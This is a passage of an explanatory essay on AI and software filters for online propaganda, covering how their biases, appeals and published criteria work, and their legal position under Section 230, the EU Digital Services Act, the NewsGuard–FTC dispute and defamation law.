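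There is less evidence for the second step, that people given the choice will cut off the other side, and it is mixed. On X, the people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while Perplexity's users leaned Democratic, so people do seem to choose their fact-checker along party lines. But Republicans, like Democrats, asked for checks more often on posts by Republicans. That would be surprising if Republicans only wanted to use the checks against Democrats, although some may have been hoping to hear that their own side was right.

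What gets hidden probably depends largely on what users type. An instruction to hide "left-wing propaganda" hides posts from one camp, while "posts that call opponents traitors" would hide posts from both, but probably more from the user's allies, as the toxicity filter did. Users might then delete the instruction.

A filter can learn a user's standards instead of asking the user to state them. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues, in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, built a model that used one person's judgments of tweets to predict how that person would judge other tweets. The predictions influenced people's own judgments, and the influence grew over time. It was weaker when people had to write down their reasons. After a few months with such a filter, it might be hard to tell whether the user or the software was deciding what to flag.

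In *Biased by Design*, Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2025) accept that propaganda detectors will be biased and suggest making use of the bias. Readers would choose among detectors with openly different politics. They might begin with one close to their own views, since people trust what confirms their beliefs, and the tool would gradually introduce other perspectives. The slight discomfort of meeting a conflicting view is supposed to make them think.

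With the Ohio cartoon, a detector that leans towards business might underline "traitors", while one that leans towards environmentalists might ignore the cartoon and flag the company's line about the golf course. A reader who saw both sets of flags would learn more than from either alone. Using both detectors suits highlights and labels far better than hiding, because a filter that hid everything either one flagged would hide both posts.

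Zavolokina and colleagues support the proposal with interviews and observations of users, which can show how people react to the idea but not whether they would keep an opposing detector switched on. An experiment with 1,592 Americans that accompanied the X data also gives a reason to doubt the proposal. Fact-checks by chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, but Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok. Announcing a detector's politics might give the readers who most need the detector an excuse to ignore it.

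### Judging behaviour instead of content

Many people hope to avoid the argument over content by having filters ignore what a post says and flag it only if the accounts spreading it are secretly working together. Facebook has used a rule against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" since 2018. The attraction is that the same test applies to every cause. In 2022, for instance, Meta removed a network of fake accounts promoting American interests abroad and linked it to people associated with the US military. A person can also disprove the accusation. The real Ohio mother could do so by showing that she lives in Ohio, even though she can't prove that her cartoon isn't propaganda.

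The rule misses a lot. It doesn't catch a state broadcaster that posts under its own name or a commentator who sincerely repeats the broadcaster's claims, because neither is hiding anything. It also misses a skilled contractor who works alone from a single account, because there is no coordination to detect.

It also doesn't remove human judgment. Somebody must decide how much similarity is suspicious, which networks to investigate first, and whether thirty people who posted the same cartoon at 7 p.m. are a front for someone else or just members of a club. Those decisions can affect some people more than others, as the false positives did in the Telegram experiment. People who hide their names to avoid arrest by their government can also look inauthentic. Hamilton 68 was built to study networks, not to check whether posts were true, but it still attached a Russian label to people whose connection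 to Russia other analysts couldn't find.

The platform holds most of the evidence about how accounts behave, such as shared devices and login records. Judging behaviour therefore shifts power from whoever defines propaganda to the platform. Outsiders can check a disputed reading of a caption, but they usually have to trust the platform's claim that accounts shared a login.

### Notice, appeal and published criteria

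Any of these deciders would be less dangerous if it told authors when their posts were flagged, let them appeal, and published its rules, though each of these safeguards has limits.

A useful notice states which post was affected, what was done to it, the specific reason and the name of whoever made the decision. The Ohio mother can't respond to "Your post may violate our standards" because it doesn't tell her what the problem was. If the notice said "We moved this post down because 30 accounts shared the same image within an hour", she could explain that the accounts belong to her residents' group. NewsGuard gives publishers a chance to respond before it marks them down, whereas the sites on PropOrNot's list learned from the news that they were on it.

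Appeals work only if someone other than the original decision-maker can reverse the decision, and even then they can't make up for an inaccurate filter. The invented filter that hid 585 posts was wrong about 495 of them. If 5% of the people who wrote those 495 posts appealed and all of them won, reviewers would restore about 25 posts and leave 470 hidden. The share of flags overturned on appeal is therefore a poor measure of a filter's errors. Reviewers would get a better estimate by checking a random sample of all flagged posts, including those nobody appealed.

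Publishing criteria takes the least effort of the three and is the easiest to do badly. PropOrNot published criteria, but they were so broad that they caught ordinary dissent. Hamilton 68 published its method but not its list, so nobody outside could see how its makers had applied the method. Releasing the list would have exposed hundreds of private people to harassment as supposed Russian agents. The makers could instead have told each account holder privately and let an independent auditor inspect the whole list. There is less reason for secrecy with websites and official accounts, so a rater can publish each entry with the evidence for it.

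Developers who use language models can also publish the results of a swap test, like those run by Chupilkin and by Khan and colleagues. They would swap the parties, countries or companies named in a thousand posts and report how often the verdict changed. For example, the Ohio caption could accuse the legislators of selling out to "the unions" instead of "Big Tech". Some changes would be reasonable, because swapping names can make a true claim false, but it would be easy to catch a filter that flagged "traitors" only when conservatives typed it. Journalists or rival developers could run the test too, because it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

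These safeguards are hardest to apply to filters that run in the browser. The developer often doesn't know which posts the extension has hidden and, to protect users' privacy, shouldn't know, so the developer can't notify the people who wrote them. The developer could offer a public page where anyone can paste in a post and see how the default settings would treat it, but propagandists would use it to test their rewrites. Limiting each verified person to a few checks a day would let ordinary users look up their own posts without giving propagandists thousands of attempts.

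## What does the law say about filters and those who run them?

American law protects people who build filters from most lawsuits by authors whose posts the filters hide, but it gives the builders no clear right to run a filter on a platform that objects. American platforms can mostly filter as they like, while platforms in the European Union must tell authors what they did and why. Labels carry an extra risk because a false one can defame the person it names.

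### Protection for people who build filters

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but Section 230(c)(2) also protects filtering. Paragraph A covers services and users that hide material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Paragraph B covers anyone who gives others the technical means to hide such material, and it doesn't mention good faith.

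*Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, describes the history behind Section 230. In 1991 a court held that an online service that filtered nothing wasn't responsible for its users' words. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy, which did filter, was responsible for whatever it missed. These rulings made it safest for a company not to filter at all, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to change that.

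If Bouncer hid the real Ohio mother's cartoon and she sued Imbue for her lost audience, Paragraph B would probably defeat her claim. The law doesn't mention propaganda, but the Ninth Circuit refused to limit its phrase "otherwise objectionable" to sex and violence, and thought that spam and adware could qualify.

But the same ruling held, by two votes to one, that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a rival's product to suppress competition. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users didn't seem to like, and its software began to block Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes was blocking them to win its customers. The court let the case continue but didn't decide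 whether the allegation was true. The dissenting judge thought the majority was rewriting a law it found too broad.

For propaganda filters, the limit matters most when the developer has something to sell. A public relations agency could lose its protection if it gave away a filter set to hide a rival agency's campaigns. A filter that hides only left-wing propaganda is biased, but its developer probably isn't competing with the propagandists in the sense the court meant.

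Goldman objects in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* that the decision exposes makers of security software to more lawsuits and will make them hesitate to block real threats. The length of the case supports him, since Enigma sued in early 2017 and the two companies were still arguing in the trial court in 2024.

A later decision could make such cases more expensive to defend. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that a company can't appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230. The court reasoned that the section "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group, warned that services without Meta's money will have to pay to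 fight lawsuits that Section 230 should ultimately defeat. An engineer who runs a free extension might well delete it rather than pay to defend it.

### The extension that unfollows everything

A platform may also sue a filter's developer. In 2021 Facebook sent a threatening letter to Louis Barclay, a British developer whose extension, Unfollow Everything, emptied a user's news feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. He took it down rather than risk a lawsuit, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*.

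Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version of the tool that would also let users donate data to a study of their well-being. Before releasing it, he sued Meta in May 2024. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he asked the court to declare that paragraph B protected him from liability for releasing the tool. Failing that, he wanted a ruling that it did not violate Meta's terms of service or the federal and California laws on computer access.

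EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), filed with two other civil liberties groups, argued that Congress meant to protect tools that give users more control. This reading is reasonable, since the law's stated aims include encouraging technology that maximises user control. But courts had mostly used paragraph B to protect developers from people whose material their software blocked, while Zuckerman wanted it to protect him from the platform his software would run on.

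In November 2024 the judge dismissed the case without answering the question. Zuckerman hadn't written the tool yet, so the judge couldn't know how it would interact with Facebook. The dismissal left Zuckerman free to sue again, but the Knight Institute, which represented him, now lists the case as concluded.

Under the ruling, developers may have to build a tool before they can find out whether it is legal. Goldman points out in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* that Facebook might still have been able to block the tool by technical means even if the developer had won.

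### How a platform or a browser store can stop a lawful filter

A platform can also enforce its terms of service. Facebook and X both restrict automated access, and a developer or user who breaks the terms can lose an account or be sued for breach of contract. Losing an account is serious for a developer, who needs one to test the filter. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension, Ad Observer, collected political advertisements from volunteers' feeds.

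Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation can be sued or even prosecuted. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures broke this law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop, even though the users had given permission.

The legal risk therefore depends a good deal on what the extension does. Vigil changes a page that X has already sent to the user's browser, so X would find it hard to argue that Vigil broke into its computers. Unfollow Everything sends commands to Facebook's servers through the user's account, which is closer to what Power Ventures did. A filter that automatically blocked or reported suspected propagandists would carry a similar risk.

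Copyright law could matter even for a filter that only edits the page. The German publisher Axel Springer argues that ad blockers unlawfully alter its websites' code when they change how a page appears. In July 2025 Germany's highest civil court sent the case back to a lower court. If Springer wins, German developers of propaganda filters could also face legal risk.

Browser stores also set their own rules. Google requires each extension in the Chrome Web Store to have a single, narrow purpose and to limit its use of people's data. It also forbids extensions from running code they download after review, though a filter can still download an updated list of suspect domains. In April 2019 Google and Mozilla removed Dissenter, an extension for commenting on any web page, from their stores. Its maker, the social network Gab, responded by building its own browser, which few filter developers could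 afford to do.

### Platforms' own filters in the United States

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If X hides the real Ohio mother's cartoon, she can't claim that X violated her constitutional right to free speech.

Platforms such as X have free-speech rights too. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, because legislators thought the platforms were suppressing conservatives. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expression, much like editing a newspaper, and that a state can't interfere just to produce a political balance it prefers.

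A platform that ranks posts lower under its own written rules on propaganda is therefore in a strong legal position. The majority left open how the Constitution treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and lets the system work out what that means. The same doubt would apply to a platform that told a language model to "hide propaganda" without defining it. A detailed policy would probably be easier to defend in court and easier for people who post to understand.

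### What European platforms owe the author

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms set their own rules on legal content but gives authors rights when a platform enforces them. The main duties work like this:

- **Reasons.** A platform that removes or demotes a post must tell the author why, which rule or law it applied and whether it used automation. There is an exception for deceptive commercial posts sent in bulk.
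- **Complaints.** Authors have at least six months to complain free of charge, and software alone can't decide the complaint. They can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decision isn't binding.
- **Trusted flaggers.** National regulators can give expert organisations this status, and platforms must handle their reports first. An organisation that sends too many inaccurate reports can lose it.
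- **A feed without profiling.** Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling the user.

If the Ohio mother lived in Europe, the platform would therefore have to tell her that it had moved her cartoon down. If a reader's browser extension filtered it, she would get no notice, because these duties fall on the services that host posts.

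The trusted-flagger system covers illegal content, and most propaganda is legal. The EU has occasionally banned particular sources. In March 2022 it prohibited the distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, including through online platforms. Like any filter based on a list of sources, such a ban also blocks accurate reports from those sources.

Regulators and courts have enforced the EU's Digital Services Act, though slowly. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta's appeals process broke the rules, because it didn't seem to let users explain their side or provide evidence. The same month, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to a feed based on profiling after they had chosen another one. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. The Commission found that X's blue "verified"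 ticks misled users about who was behind an account, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The government can also put pressure on raters. Since 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, has been in dispute with NewsGuard, a company whose ratings of news sites advertisers also use.

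In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He became chairman in January 2025. That May the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its methods, communications and customers' identities. In September the agency approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

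NewsGuard sued in February 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the antitrust investigation a pretext for punishing journalism that Ferguson dislikes. NewsGuard says the merger condition followed lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating. It denies political bias and notes that it scores Fox News above the left-leaning MSNBC. It also argues that the government couldn't legally punish it even if its ratings were biased.

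The FTC defends itself in its *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, which Ferguson wrote himself. The order says the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising. It says the FTC hadn't singled out NewsGuard, because the demand sent to the company was one of 17 still outstanding. It adds that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published and that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation. NewsGuard had put those costs at more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

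In April 2026, the FTC announced action with several states against alleged collusion among the largest advertising agencies (FTC, 2026). Three of them, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, settled and agreed, among other things, not to direct clients' advertising according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" unless the client explicitly asks. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made things worse by cutting it off from more customers. A judge refused to block the FTC's actions for the time being, because NewsGuard hadn't shown harm that a later ruling couldn't repair.

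NewsGuard appealed. A federal appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026 and questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm from the FTC's orders, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal still appeared to be undecided in early December.

The FTC has a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from agreeing to boycott a publisher. But the settlement seems to go further, because it also restricts an agency that decides on its own to use a reliability rating. The number of demands the FTC sent is weak evidence against retaliation if it disliked what several of the recipients said. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that received a similar demand, won a court order against the demand in August 2025, and an appeals court left the order in place that October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

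Installing NewsGuard's extension is still legal. The pressure falls on the advertising income that helps pay for the ratings, so a government could weaken a filter without regulating what users install.

### Calling someone a propagandist

Section 230 mostly protects people who hide or pass on others' words. A label is its author's own statement, so the author may have to defend it in court. Hiding a post without comment is legally safer than labelling it.

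In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally has to show that a false statement of fact damaged their reputation. Opinions are usually safe if they don't imply false facts. A private person normally has to prove that the speaker was at least careless, while a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

| Label on the Ohio cartoon | Probable risk in the United States |
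|---|---|
| "Name calling: 'traitors'" | Low, because readers can see the word and judge for themselves |
| "Propaganda" | Fairly low, because the word is vague and mostly expresses a judgment |
| "30 accounts posted this picture within an hour" | Low if the count is right |
| "Posted by a paid foreign agent" | High if wrong, because it is a damaging claim that evidence can disprove |

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023) is a rough guide to when a label counts as a factual claim rather than an opinion, although the case concerned false advertising between competitors. The court held that "malicious" and "threat" could be factual claims when a security company applied them to software, but that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be one. Similarly, a developer who advertises its propaganda detection as scientifically accurate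 may make its labels sound more like findings of fact.

Publishing the criteria helps, but it isn't a complete defence. Malwarebytes argued that reasonable users wouldn't be misled because it had explained its terms. The court rejected this at an early stage because Enigma alleged that hundreds of its users had complained after seeing the warnings (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*). Consortium News, a left-leaning site, sued NewsGuard for giving it low ratings, but NewsGuard says a New York court dismissed the suit in March 2025 because the ratings were protected editorial opinion.

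Automation makes carelessness easier to prove. If a developer's own tests showed that 85% of flags were wrong, as in the invented feed, a court might find it careless to put "paid foreign agent" beside a private person's name. Language models can also invent facts when they explain a label. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist who received the answer didn't believe it. A filter's developer would find it harder to argue that readers didn't believe a label, because labels are meant to be believed.

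The defamation risk is greater in England, where the person who made the statement generally has to prove it true, though the claimant must first show serious harm. A developer who wants to limit the risk everywhere can describe the post instead of the person who posted it.

### Could the law make platforms open their feeds?

Utah has come closest. Its Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 and effective July 2026, requires social media companies to let users move their data, including their connections, to other services. Companies must also provide open interfaces for sharing that data. The law would help someone leave X for a network with labellers, but it doesn't clearly give an outside filter the right to hide or reorder posts inside X's app.

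Some proposals in Congress go further. The ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, would let users appoint an outside service to manage their accounts and settings. Sammy's Law would require large platforms to open children's accounts to safety software chosen by their parents. A similar rule for adults could let filters work in phone apps, where browser extensions don't. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask, but it doesn't require this of social media feeds.

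Privacy is a serious obstacle because a filter that reads a user's feed also reads posts that friends meant only for each other, and the friends haven't agreed to that. A law could require the filter to run on the user's device or bar it from storing what it reads.

Platforms would probably also cite Moody and argue that the state was interfering with their editorial choices. The argument seems weaker here than it was against the Florida and Texas laws, because the user would choose the filter and everyone else's feed would stay the same. But the platform would still have to build and maintain access for software that undoes its choices, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a state can require that.
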